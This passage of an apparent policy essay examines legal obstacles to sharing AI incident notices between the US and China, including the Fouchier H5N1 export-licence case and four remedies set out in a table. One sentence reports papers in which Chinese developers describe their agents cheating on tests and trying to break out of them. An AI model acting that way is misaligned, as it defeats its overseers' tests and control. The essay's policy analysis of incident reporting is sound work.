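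Z.ai said the ledger listed only flaws that were already public, whereas the launch reports describe it as tracking all 2,436. Both could be right if it gave details of the 53 public flaws and only a count or a status for the others. The ledger would then have revealed little that an attacker could use, so its removal would be harder to justify on security grounds.

Chinese companies still publish some awkward findings. Homeland Security News Wire found papers from 2026 in which Chinese developers describe their agents cheating and trying to break out of tests. But managers and officials can decide what goes into such papers, and a paper published months after an incident is too late to serve as a warning.

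### The bird flu paper that needed an export licence

Publishing information to everyone avoids most American export rules, but other countries' rules can still apply. In 2012, the Dutch government told Ron Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his revised H5N1 paper from Rotterdam to *Science* in Washington. H5N1 was on the European Union's list of controlled pathogens, and the government treated his methods as technology for producing it.

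EU law exempted basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. Fouchier thought both exemptions covered his work, but he applied for a licence under protest and got it in late April. His employer, Erasmus Medical Center, went to court to establish that he had never needed permission.

Erasmus Medical Center lost its case in September 2013. The district court in Haarlem held that the exemptions had to be narrow because the law was meant to prevent the spread of biological weapons. It did not accept that the work was only basic research, since Fouchier had pursued a practical goal in making the virus spread through the air. It also rejected the public domain argument, because Fouchier had chosen and combined well-known methods in a new way. European virologists complained to the European Commission that the ruling could subject ordinary research to the decisions of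 export officials.

In July 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam set the judgment aside on procedural grounds. Fouchier had received the licence he asked for, so the court found that the medical centre had nothing left to appeal against. It did not decide whether he had needed a licence, so a scientist in the same position today still wouldn't know whether they need one.

Fouchier had to send his paper to the editors before it was published, and so before it was in the public domain. American regulations deal with this problem by treating a manuscript as published when its author submits it to a journal intending to make it public. An AI company in Europe could face the same problem if it wanted to publish an account of how its model had helped somebody alter a virus. By the Haarlem court's reasoning, it would not help that each step was already in a textbook.

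### Four ways to clear a notice in time

The two governments could remove many of these delays before an incident. The table compares four remedies.

| Remedy | How it would work | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| A standing licence | The Commerce Department permits incident notices to a named Chinese office. Beijing gives its own companies a standing approval under the Data Security Law. | Classified information, trade secrets and Chinese state secrets. Either government could also cancel it, in the American case possibly by an unpublished letter. |
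| Pre-cleared templates | Lawyers on both sides approve each field, and the kind of answer it may contain, in advance. | Follow-up questions, and any fact that nobody thought of when they wrote the template |
| Emergency authority | One senior official on duty can approve a release within an hour and explain it afterwards. | Cases in which the official is unsure and waits. A company that acts before the approval still takes the legal risk. |
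| Publication to all | The company posts the notice online and relies on the exemption for published information. | Anything classified or too dangerous to publish. Chinese secrecy law still applies, and European law may too. |

Templates and a standing licence would work best together. The licence should cover exactly what the template asks for, so that an engineer who fills in the template correctly doesn't need a lawyer. The United States could provide its part of the licence through a fairly small change to its existing exception for cybersecurity exports, adding the Chinese response team as a permitted recipient for incident response only. The amended exception would cover items such as a tool that detects the agent, but not a copy of the agent.

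The US Treasury, which leads the AI talks with China, may have enough influence to get this done. The Commerce Department issued November's chip rule, but the announcement, as quoted by WilmerHale, described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

Emergency authority is still necessary for unusual cases, such as an incident involving a military AI agent or a warning based on a spy's information. The intelligence agencies' rule on imminent threats to life is a reasonable model, if the US government makes clear that it covers patients in a rival's hospitals. Publication should be the fallback for simple facts that everyone needs, such as which product to disconnect, once a patch exists.

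None of this requires a treaty, but Beijing would have to say which office can approve a notice under Article 36 and how long approval may take. The two sides could then send each other a fictional notice, putting it through every real approval and timing the process. If that takes longer than the thirty-six hours the company needed to detect its agent, legal approval is a bigger source of delay than monitoring.
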